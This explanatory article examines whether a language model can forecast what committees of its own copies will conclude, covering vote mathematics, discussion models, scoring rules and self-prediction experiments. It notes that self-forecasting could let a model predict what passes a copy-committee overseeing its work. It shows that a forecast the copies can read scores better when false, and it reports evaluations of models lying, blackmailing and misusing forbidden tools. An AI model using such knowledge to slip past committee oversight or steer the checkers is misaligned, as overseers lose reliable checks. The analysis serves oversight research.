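# Can a language model forecast what many copies of itself will conclude together?

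## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often run a model many times on the same question, then keep the most common answer or let the runs read and criticise each other's work. Here, a *copy* is one such run, and a *committee* is several copies whose answers are combined. All copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour), but each copy does its own random sampling. The question is whether a single copy can predict what the committee will conclude.

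In an invented example, a researcher asks a model whether 3,599 is a prime number and allows only yes or no as a reply. The model replies yes. In a fresh conversation, the researcher asks what percentage of 25 copies of the same model would reply yes, and the model forecasts 90. The researcher then runs the 25 copies, and 17 of them (68 percent) reply yes. The forecast was right about which answer would win, but it was 22 points too high on the share of yes votes. It also didn't predict whether the majority would be correct. The majority was wrong, because 3,599 is 59 times 61.

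Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest published experiment, in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They put two-option questions to five open models, drew 25 answers per question from each model at each of two sampling settings, and separately asked the models to forecast the vote. The forecasting prompt was "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" Because the forecast was about language models in general rather than copies of the same model, the experiment is closely related to the invented case but does not test it directly.

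The answer matters to people who supervise AI systems because some oversight schemes use committees of copies to check work that humans cannot check in full. If one copy could forecast the committee's conclusions, an overseer would know which questions the copies would disagree on before doing all 25 runs. A model could also use this skill to work out what would get past a committee checking its own work.

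### Why copies of one model differ

A model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities before the draw. As Foster (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Mix?*, a temperature below one makes the likeliest tokens likelier still, while a temperature above one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At zero, the software picks the top-ranked token every time. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If yes has probability 0.70 and no has 0.30 at temperature 1, yes rises to about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at temperature 2.

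When the model reasons in writing before it answers, one different word early on can send the whole chain of reasoning somewhere else. Many chains can also end in the same answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) therefore defines the probability of an answer *a* to a question *x* as a sum over every chain of reasoning *y* that ends in it:

P(a | x) = Σ π(y | x), over all y whose final answer is a

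Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly the chain y. The model's *answer distribution* is the full set of these probabilities, one for each possible answer. Nobody can list all the chains, so researchers estimate the distribution by running copies and counting their answers. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 samples per question. In its example, a model asked for the main city of France mostly answers Paris but sometimes Toulouse or Marseille.

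A model's answer distribution can be lopsided even when the question calls for a uniform one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model returned heads 85 percent of the time when asked for a coin flip, and G nearly half the time when asked for a random letter.

As long as the copies answer separately, the distribution of the model's answers directly determines how a committee's votes are expected to split. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) treats one model as a population of survey respondents. As the population grows, the fraction that agrees with a statement, called the *vote share*, approaches the probability that the model agrees with it. With 25 copies, the vote share still varies around that probability.

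On ordinary servers, copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues describe running a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero on a request to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token is chosen. When the engineers kept the order of addition constant,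 all 1,000 texts matched.

Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value. For such a model, the provider's settings determine the spread among copies.

Copies of a model often agree. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9 percent of question-model pairs. Foster tested Gemma 4 on a game where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either of two options. Reasoning before it chose, the model picked the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each option first half the time, so the pooled replies split 50–50, but a committee given any one version of the prompt would have been unanimous. An answer distribution therefore applies to an exact prompt, and a forecaster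 who does not know the order of the options may be forecasting a different committee from the one that will be run.

### Three kinds of committee and four targets

In the simplest committee, the copies *vote*. Each copy answers alone, and the most common answer wins. This is usually called a "majority vote" even when no answer gets more than half the votes. When the copies write out their reasoning first and only the final answers count, the method is called *self-consistency*, a term researchers also use for how often the answers agree.

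In a *discussion*, the copies read one another's answers and revise their own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) sets out the standard procedure. Every copy gives a first answer. In each later round, it sees the question again with the previous round's answers from the copies it is linked to, which may be all of them or only a few, and all copies revise at the same time. After the final round they vote. The main experiments use five copies and two, three or five rounds. A plain vote is the case with zero rounds. To forecast a discussion, a copy needs to know the distribution of first-round answers and predict how it would react to being outnumbered.

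In *adversarial debate*, two copies are assigned opposite sides to argue, and a judge decides. A copy may have to defend an answer it would rarely give by itself, so its answer distribution may be of little use for predicting the result, and the forecaster has to predict what the judge will find persuasive. In papers, the term "multi-agent debate" usually refers to what this section calls discussion.

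For each kind of committee there are four things one might forecast.

| Target | Vote | Discussion | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning answer | Most common answer | Most common answer after the last round | Side the judge picks |
| Vote share | Fraction of copies giving an answer | The same fraction after the last round | Fraction of repeated debates that a side wins |
| Agreement | Whether the top share passes a threshold set beforehand, say 80 percent | Whether the copies have converged by the last round | Whether repeated debates end the same way |
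| Correctness | Whether the winning answer is true | Whether the winning answer is true | Whether the winning side is right |

The winning answer, the vote share and the degree of agreement are facts about the model and the procedure, so anyone can settle them by running the committee. Whether the committee is right depends on the world, and running more copies will not settle it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that on 35 yes/no questions from the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, the majority answer among 25 copies of the model GPT-OSS-120B was right about 9 percent of the time, where a coin would be right half the time. The sample is small, but the upper end of the interval around that figure is 17 percent. A perfect forecast of those votes would have mostly predicted wrong answers. So a model can be excellent at predicting its committee's votes and still be unable to predict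 whether the committee is right.

### Scoring a forecast

The *hit rate* is the fraction of questions on which the forecaster names the winning answer, so 83 right out of 100 is a hit rate of 83 percent. It is easy to understand, but a forecaster can get a high hit rate without any skill. If yes wins on 80 of those 100 questions, someone who always says yes scores 80 percent.

*Correlation* suits forecasts of vote share. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the real shares. Forecasts of 60, 70 and 80 percent for real shares of 20, 30 and 40 percent have a correlation of exactly 1, although each is 40 points too high. For this reason, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) also reports the average size of the miss and the bias, which is the average miss with its sign kept and shows whether the forecasts lean high or low. Both are 40 points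 in the example. The study covers how often models behave in certain ways, not how committees vote.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives yes a 70 percent chance of winning on each of 50 questions, yes should win on about 35 of them. Calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster who says 70 percent for every question is perfectly calibrated on any set where yes wins 70 percent of the time.

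The *Brier score* penalises both poor calibration and a failure to tell questions apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. In the invented case, if the forecast of 90 percent is read as the probability that any one copy replies yes, its average score against the 17 yes and 8 no replies is 0.266. That is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored, even though the forecast correctly predicted a yes majority.

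No forecaster could have scored zero there. Even one who knew that 68 percent would reply yes would have scored about 0.22, because individual copies' replies are random. Vote shares are noisy too. If the true probability of yes is 0.70, the yes share in a committee of 25 will commonly fall anywhere from about 61 to 79 percent. Blandfort and Pawar account for this noise with a *noise ceiling*, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measurements. They drop cases where behaviour is too noisy or too constant to rank. Without a ceiling, a low correlation could mean either that the model cannot predict its own behaviour or that no predictor could have done well.

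### What a self-forecast has to beat

A *self-forecast* is a model's prediction of what it, or a committee of its copies, will answer. A good score alone does not show self-knowledge, because a model can get one in simpler ways.

The simplest way to forecast is for the model to answer the question itself and assume that its copies will do the same. If 24 of 25 copies agree, a single answer matches the winner 96 percent of the time without any insight. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) include this comparison in *Me, Myself, and π*. They give a model ethical dilemmas with two options and measure how its choices split over ten runs with written reasoning. Then, without allowing reasoning, they ask it to predict its eventual choice and, separately, to choose. The prediction shows insight only if it is closer to the reasoned choices than the unreasoned choice is. This is close to a direct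 test of forecasting a vote share, with the ten runs standing in for the committee.

Another baseline is a constant guess. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B to predict, for each subject, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and it answered 0 percent for every subject. If a model rarely abandons correct answers, this prediction has a small average error. But it doesn't show which subjects the model is weakest on, so Blandfort and Pawar assign any constant prediction a correlation of zero.

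The *generic control* is the same forecasting question, with the same information, asked about AI systems in general. A model's training data includes a lot about how AI assistants behave, and the model may forecast well from that alone. If asking "what would capable AI agents do?" works as well as asking "what would you do?", the answer draws on general knowledge. The vote-share prompt of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues is in effect a generic control, but they did not also ask the self-directed question for comparison. Forecasts from this prompt therefore cannot show that a model has any information about its own copies in particular, even if they are accurate.

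The comparison with another model is the strictest of these. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes the criterion to Felix Binder and colleagues, who in 2024 counted a model as introspecting if it predicts properties of its own outputs better than an equally informed outside model can. The margin is the *own-model advantage*, which many papers call privileged access. To make the two models equally informed, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains a model and an outside model on identical records of the first model's behaviour, then compares their predictions. Differences in general forecasting skill can still distort the result, since a strong outside model may predict a weak model better than the weak model predicts itself. Blandfort and Pawar address this by scoring each model's forecasts against every model's behaviour, to see whether the forecasts best fit the model that made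 them.

A rival company's model can also forecast GPT-5.4 fairly well just by reporting its own answer. On the scale of excess agreement in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), GPT-5.4 scores 0.27 against a fresh copy of itself and 0.20 against Claude Opus 5.

Comparing a self-forecast with the result of running a few real copies tests whether the forecast is worth having. A model could know itself quite well and still predict less accurately than the small sample. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) treats repeated yes/no calls as independent draws with a fixed probability of yes. Its bounds imply that the share observed among n copies has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), which is 22 points for five copies and 10 points for 25. Small samples also make a model look more decided than it is. If the true split is even, five copies will on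 average show a minority of 31 percent instead of 50. Five short runs are a crude method, but they need no self-knowledge, and a self-forecast that misses by 22 points, as in the invented case, does no better.

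## How predictable is a committee of copies in principle?

Even a forecaster who knew a model's answer distribution exactly would sometimes predict the wrong winner, because each committee is a new set of random draws. How often the forecaster would be wrong depends on how the committee combines its answers. The best score any self-forecast could get is derived from probability theory and simplified models of discussion, not from tests of real self-forecasts.

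### Votes

Suppose each of n copies replies yes with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of them reply yes is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k copies out of n. In a committee of 25, yes wins if at least 13 copies choose it, so the chance of a yes majority is the sum of P(k) for k from 13 to 25. The sum is 0.69 when p is 0.55, 0.85 when p is 0.60 and 0.98 when p is 0.70.

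Small errors in a model's estimate of its own p matter most when p is near 0.50. There, a change of one point in p changes the chance of a yes majority by about four points, compared with about a fiftieth of a point near 0.80. If an event has probability q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second from the forecaster's own error. When p is really 0.55 but the forecaster believes 0.45, the forecaster gives yes a 31 percent chance of winning instead of 69 percent. The expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.36, which is worse than saying 50 percent every time. A forecaster who believes p is 0.80 when it is really 0.90 is also off by ten points, but the expected score barely changes.

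Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this magnifying effect. If the correct answer is the most probable one, the chance that a vote picks it approaches 1 as the number of copies grows, even if fewer than half of the copies give it. The same argument applies to a wrong answer if it is the most probable. But their formulas are too loose for small committees. With 25 copies and p = 0.60, the simplest formula guarantees a success rate of only 0.39, while the exact rate is 0.85. With three answers whose probabilities are 40, 35 and 25 percent, the main theorem applies only above 1,200 copies.

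The binomial calculation assumes that the copies draw independently from one distribution. Shared weights give every copy the same p without making the draws dependent, but uncertainty about the prompt can make them dependent. Suppose a model replies yes 90 percent of the time when yes is listed first among the options and 30 percent of the time when it is listed second, which averages to 60 percent. If each copy gets its own random order, the chance of a yes majority is 0.85, as before. If the whole committee gets the same random order, yes wins almost every time when it is listed first and about 2 percent of the time when it is listed second, so the overall chance of a yes majority is about 0.51. Nowak mentions shared randomness and cached replies as other ways repeated calls can stop being independent.

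### Running a few copies instead

A forecaster with no self-knowledge can run one, three or five copies and predict whichever answer most of them give. This table shows how often that method picks the winning answer of a separate committee of 25, and how often someone who knows p exactly would pick it.

| Chance that one copy says yes | One run | Three runs | Five runs | Exact knowledge of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
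| 0.55 | 52% | 53% | 54% | 69% |
| 0.60 | 57% | 60% | 63% | 85% |
| 0.70 | 69% | 77% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Five runs predict the committee's conclusion nearly as well as perfect knowledge of p when p is 0.80, but little better than a coin flip when p is 0.55 or 0.60. Good self-knowledge would therefore be most useful on questions that divide the copies, where it also has to be most precise.

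For vote shares, the 22-point limit on the typical error of five runs rises to 29 points for three runs and 50 for one. The squared error of n runs averages p(1 − p)/n, so a self-forecast with a typical error of e is as accurate as p(1 − p)/e² runs. At p = 0.60, a forecast that is typically 10 points out is as accurate as 24 runs, and one that is 20 points out is as accurate as six. At p = 0.90, the same forecasts are only as accurate as nine runs and about two, because lopsided vote shares take fewer runs to estimate equally well.

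An overseer can also combine the two methods. If the self-forecast is unbiased and its error is independent of the sampling noise, a forecast as accurate as six runs, combined with five real runs, is as accurate as eleven runs, with a typical error of about 15 points at p = 0.60.

An overseer who wants to estimate how often copies disagree across a type of question has to divide a fixed number of calls between trying more questions and running each question more times. Nowak's bound on the error is smallest when the two are roughly balanced. With 1,000 calls, the overseer would run about 20 questions 50 times each.

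### Discussion as counting

Choi and colleagues model a discussion as a process in which copies count one another's answers. Each copy starts with a positive number for each possible answer, say 3 for yes and 2 for no. These numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, from which the copy draws a set of probabilities, one for each answer. It then draws its answer according to those probabilities. Over many repetitions, it answers yes 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent, of the time. Choi and colleagues call this percentage the copy's belief in the answer.

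Suppose five such copies answer and each reads all five answers, including its own. Each copy adds one to its yes number for every yes it reads and one to its no number for every no. After four yes answers and one no, the numbers are 7 and 3, and the belief in yes is 70 percent. After two yes answers and three no, they are 5 and 5, and the belief is 50 percent.

Before anyone has answered, the expected number of yes answers is 5 × 0.6 = 3. The expected belief after the round is therefore (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is 60 percent again. The same thing happens with any numbers. If a copy's numbers add up to A, its belief is p and it reads N answers, the expected new belief is

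(pA + pN)/(A + N) = p

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Choi and colleagues apply the result to the correct answer and conclude that discussion does not change correctness on average. Since the update treats all answers alike, the expected share of every wrong answer stays constant too.

This means that the expected vote share after any number of rounds is the same as before the discussion. The result of any single discussion is still hard to predict, and the probability that yes wins a majority can change. For example, if 25 copies start with the numbers 3 and 2, yes wins an immediate vote with probability 0.85, but a vote after one round of discussion with probability 0.78. The probability falls because all the copies read the same first-round answers and move the same way, so unusually few yes answers in the first round make every copy less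 likely to vote yes in the second.

The size of the starting numbers also matters. Copies that start with 30 and 20 also say yes 60 percent of the time, but after a round of four yes answers and one no, their belief rises only to 62 percent instead of 70. Researchers cannot distinguish these two models by running isolated copies. To forecast a discussion, they also need to know how much the copies' beliefs shift in response to answers.

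The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. This holds when identical copies all read one another, but it can fail when they don't. Choi and colleagues give an example with three copies in a line, each starting with a count of 1 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong answer, where only the copy at one end answers correctly at first. After the update, their beliefs in the right answer are 50, 40 and 25 percent. The middle copy reads all three, and their average is about 38 percent, so its expected belief falls in the next round. Choi and colleagues conjecture that such drifts stay small in short discussions. If the copies have different role prompts and so start with different beliefs, the pooled belief is still a martingale as long as everyone reads everyone and the starting counts have the same total for each copy.

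The assumption that each answer counts as one vote, whatever argument comes with it, is more doubtful. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, point out that simple counting ignores the order in which a copy reads the answers and the chance that its own reasoning improves its belief. They prove that if copies state their confidence, weight each answer by it, and tend to be more confident when they are right, the expected belief in the correct answer rises. Suppose yes is correct and a round goes three to two in its favour. If the right answers carry a weight of 1.2 and the wrong ones 0.8, a belief of 60 percent rises to about 65. If the weights are reversed, it falls to about 55, so the benefit depends on whether copies are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to the count. After reading the others'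 answers, each copy makes its own assessment, and its belief drifts towards the truth if that assessment favours the correct answer more than its previous belief did.

### Discussion as inference

A rival account drops the counting altogether. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, suppose that a copy first infers a *latent concept*, an unstated idea of what the question is about, and then answers on that basis. It treats the other copies' responses as evidence about the concept. The probability of its next response is proportional to

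Σ P(response | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × Π P(peer response | θ)

where the sum runs over all concepts θ and the product over all the responses the copy has just read. Without that product, the formula describes a copy answering alone.

Under this account, one good argument can outweigh several poor ones. In an invented example, a copy gives the correct reading of a question a probability of 40 percent, then sees one careful argument that is 10 times as likely under the correct reading and four bare answers that are each 1.5 times as likely under the wrong one. The odds on the correct reading become (0.4/0.6) × 10/1.5⁴, or about 1.3 to 1, so its probability rises to 57 percent. In the counting model, a copy that started at 40 percent (starting numbers 2 and 3) would have dropped to 30 percent after seeing one right answer and four wrong ones. The number of bare answers also matters under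 this account, since eight instead of four would lower the probability of the correct reading to 21 percent.

Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical copies grows, the chance that another round of discussion changes which concept they find most likely goes to zero. The outcome of a large discussion is therefore easy to forecast after the first round, though it may be wrong. They say a model has a *misconception* if, for most questions that come from one concept, it finds a wrong concept the better explanation. The more copies share a misconception, the lower their expected correctness after discussion, and copies of one model share all their misconceptions. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes the effect as compounding, because each copy is already biased towards the error and each peer that agrees strengthens the bias.

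Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use the same framework to prove that discussion beats a majority vote on the first answers. The proof requires at least one first-round response that fits the true concept better than any other. It also assumes that the model assigns the question a higher probability under the true concept than under any wrong one. This assumption is the reverse of Estornell and Liu's definition of a misconception, so the theorem excludes the case where Estornell and Liu expect discussion to do harm. Hu and colleagues also treat responses as independent once the concept is fixed, and acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases would violate this. Their test results do not always match the theorem. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.0 percent after discussion and 81.8 percent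 by majority vote.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two accounts are compatible. They hold that discussion is neutral when the copies are symmetric and helps when one contributes a correct and informative response. This reconciles the theorems but does not settle how real copies behave. A group of identical copies that all read one another can contain a correct response, and the two accounts differ on its effect. In one, it counts as a single vote, while in the other its influence depends on its content. A forecaster would have to know which account fits the model and how likely such a response is to appear. If each copy independently has a 5 percent chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent in a committee of five and 72 percent in a committee of 25.

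### Copying until everyone agrees

Some discussions continue until the copies are unanimous. The simplest case is neutral copying, in which copies have no preference between the answers and repeat what they hear. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) analyses a version in which a random listener adopts a random speaker's answer at each step.

The share of yes answers rises when a yes copy speaks to a no copy and falls when a no copy speaks to a yes copy. These two events are equally likely at any split, because each pair of copies is as likely to talk in one direction as in the other. The expected share therefore never changes, so the share is another martingale. The process can only stop at 0 or 100 percent, so a group that starts at 60 percent yes must end at unanimous yes with probability 0.6 to keep the average at 60 percent.

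If a forecaster knows the starting split and the rule exactly, the best forecast is still 0.6. Its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. Knowing everything about the copies helps so little here because the random order of the conversations determines the outcome.

Suppose three copies are split 2–1, and let h be the chance that the initial majority wins. The next change is equally likely to give that majority a 3–0 win or leave it in a 1–2 minority. From the minority, its chance of winning is 1 − h, so h = ½ + ½(1 − h), which gives h = 2/3.

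Neutral copying also removes the advantage of having many voters. If each copy initially says yes with probability 0.60, yes wins a vote among 25 copies with probability 0.85. After neutral copying, yes wins with probability 0.60, however large the group. Tanaka's proof covers only complete copying. When listeners move only part of the way towards what they hear, the average still holds steady, but Tanaka reports eventual agreement as a simulation result, not a proved one.

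*Conformist* copying favours the larger side by more than its share. Tanaka models a similar tendency by letting speakers sample at a temperature below one, which exaggerates whatever lean they have. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds are squared. Now apply that squaring to the whole group: at each step one random copy answers again, and its odds of saying yes are the square of the group's odds. In a group split 60/40, the odds go from 1.5 to 2.25, so the copy says yes with probability 0.69. The chance that the initial majority wins now depends on the size of the group:

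| Starting split | Neutral copying | Conformist copying |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 15–10 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 60–40 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

In the extreme case where every copy joins the visible majority, the first round decides the outcome, and forecasting the discussion is the same problem as forecasting a vote. Conformity therefore makes the end of a discussion easier to predict from its beginning, whether or not the majority is right. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that the group develops a collective bias once conformity passes a threshold relative to the copies' initial bias and the noise in their answers.

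### Forecasts that the copies can read

So far we have assumed that the forecast doesn't affect the committee. But if the copies see it before they vote, it becomes part of the prompt and may change their answers. Herbert Simon studied the human version of this problem in 1954, asking whether a pollster could publish a correct election forecast when some voters switch to the expected winner and others rally to the underdog. That year the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked more generally whether someone who can predict a social event in private can also publish a correct prediction of it.

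Their answer was yes, on the main condition that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, without jumps. On a graph of the resulting vote share against the published forecast, both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast.

Suppose copies that read a forecast f vote yes with probability 0.3 + 0.5f. A published forecast of 0.9 leads to a yes probability of 0.75, and a forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.45. Only a forecast of 0.6 matches the probability it produces, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Even that forecast is right only on average, since a committee of 25 will cast exactly 15 yes votes about 16 percent of the time. A forecaster who does not know the formula can still find 0.6 by publishing a forecast, polling a large number of copies, publishing the result as the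 next forecast, and repeating. Each round halves the distance to 0.6.

If the copies instead square the odds in the forecast, as in the conformist rule, then forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true, and the forecaster determines the outcome by choosing among them. If the copies vote yes whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and no otherwise, no forecast comes true. A language model may not react smoothly to a change from "49 percent" to "50 percent" in its prompt, so the continuity condition would need testing.

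Copies of one model also differ from Simon's voters because each copy can make the forecast itself. A copy might reason about what the other copies will say and lean towards that answer. The feedback would then occur even if nobody published a forecast, and the answers of copies run in isolation would already reflect it.

A forecast that the copies can read can also influence their vote. In the example where each copy votes yes with probability 0.3 + 0.5f, f is the published forecast of that probability. Publishing 0 gives yes about a 2 percent chance of winning a vote among 25 copies, while publishing 1 gives it more than 99.9 percent. The expected Brier score is 0.3 − 0.1f, and lower is better. The truthful forecast of 0.6 therefore scores 0.24, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.20, even though only 80 percent of the copies would then vote yes. The false forecast scores better because it makes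 the copies more unanimous and so easier to predict. Keeping the forecast from the committee until after the vote removes the incentive to publish a false one.

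## Does a model know its own behaviour better than an outsider does?

To forecast a committee's answer, a copy first needs to be able to predict how a single copy tends to answer. It may have information about this that another model with the same records lacks. If it doesn't, an overseer has no special reason to ask it rather than another good forecaster. Most of the experiments below test one model's behaviour rather than a committee's, so applying their results to votes is an inference unless the text says otherwise.

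### Predicting one short reply

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed the test that most later work copies or criticises. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question and ask the model for a property of the reply it would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. Asking for a property stops the model from just replying to the inner prompt. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also give it the inner prompt alone in a separate conversation, at temperature zero, and check the prediction against that reply.

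Before extra training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model further (*fine-tuning*) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy on six other sets rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one being the better forecaster in general. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the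 gap. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

In one part of the study, Binder and colleagues came close to directly testing whether a model can forecast a vote share. They sampled 1,000 prompts 20 times each at temperature 1, both alone and inside the hypothetical question, and compared the two distributions. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The second character is "a" in 70 percent of these replies, so a calibrated model would predict "a" 70 percent of the time. On a task about lists of animals, Llama's average calibration error fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's. The training examples included only the most likely reply to each prompt, so they contained no information about the spread. Llama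 improved less on other properties.

Each of these forecasts was the spread of 20 sampled predictions, not a percentage stated by one copy. An overseer using this method would therefore replace 20 runs of the committee with 20 runs of the forecaster, which saves computation only if the committee's replies are long.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model was only repeating memorised facts about itself. They trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed its behaviour but included no new hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. If it had relied on memorised facts, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

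The suggested explanation is *self-simulation*, in which the model works out its reply internally and identifies the property in question before it writes anything. This would explain why the method failed on long replies. Models could not beat a baseline of always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply. They also did no better than another model at predicting whether they would switch answers under a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own switches with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent.

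Self-prediction training also did not clearly improve performance on a test of coordinating with copies of the same model. Of the study's tasks, coordination is the most like forecasting a committee's conclusion, because each copy has to anticipate what the others will do.

### Reports of temperature

The sampling temperature determines how much the copies' answers vary, so a copy that knew its own temperature would find it easier to forecast the vote share. Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan described a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. They counted this as a minimal kind of introspection because the temperature helped to cause the accurate report.

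Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that by this standard a patient who reads a thermometer is introspecting. They had four GPT and Gemini models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences and for other models' sentences, and were no better than chance on either. This shows that these models couldn't reliably identify their temperature, but it is a weak test of whether insiders and outsiders would differ on something they could judge.

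In a yes/no vote on single-token answers, not knowing the sampling temperature would affect a model's forecast of the vote share more than its forecast of the winner, because temperature changes the size of the lead but not which answer is ahead.

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This matters for committees because a third party can always run the model. If the copies answer in one word, a forecast takes about as much computation as a single run, so it has to be more informative than that run. If each copy reasons for thousands of words, a quick forecast takes far less computation than a single run, so it could be worth having even if it is fairly inaccurate.

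An earlier study by Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald compared models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes the result as a same-model advantage that similarity between models largely explained. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so it can predict itself well just by doing the task.

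### Predicting rates across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar ran the largest test of whether a model's description of its behaviour is really about that model. They used nine evaluations and twelve model entries from six labs. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with and without reasoning. The evaluations covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, abandoning correct answers under pushback, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misusing forbidden tools, lying under pressure, and blackmail or leaking in simulated workplaces. Two more measured how an airline service agent handled requests that its rules forbid.

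Each evaluation has many conditions, such as the 57 subjects of an exam. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition, asked for forecasts of those rates, and correlated the two. They tuned the prompts on one set of conditions and reported results on another. The average correlations were:

| Information given | Question about the model itself | Question about AI in general | Forecasts from other models |
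|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The +0.28 in the last column is for Claude Sonnet 4 given the same record. The +0.10 and +0.35 come from averaging the other models' forecasts of their own behaviour. An average of several forecasts usually beats a single one because their errors partly cancel, so comparing +0.35 with +0.24 exaggerates the outsiders' advantage. It is fairer to compare how well a model's forecasts correlate with its own behaviour (+0.27) and with other models' behaviour (+0.25), which gives an own-model advantage of 0.02.

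That comparison also deals with a weakness in the generic control, which is that a question about AI in general may pick up information about the model that answers it. In a side test on exam questions, models predicted the accuracy of other, named models. Their forecasts fitted their own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21), presumably because reading a question starts the process of answering it. The vote-share prompt that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used could have the same weakness, since it asked about language models in general.

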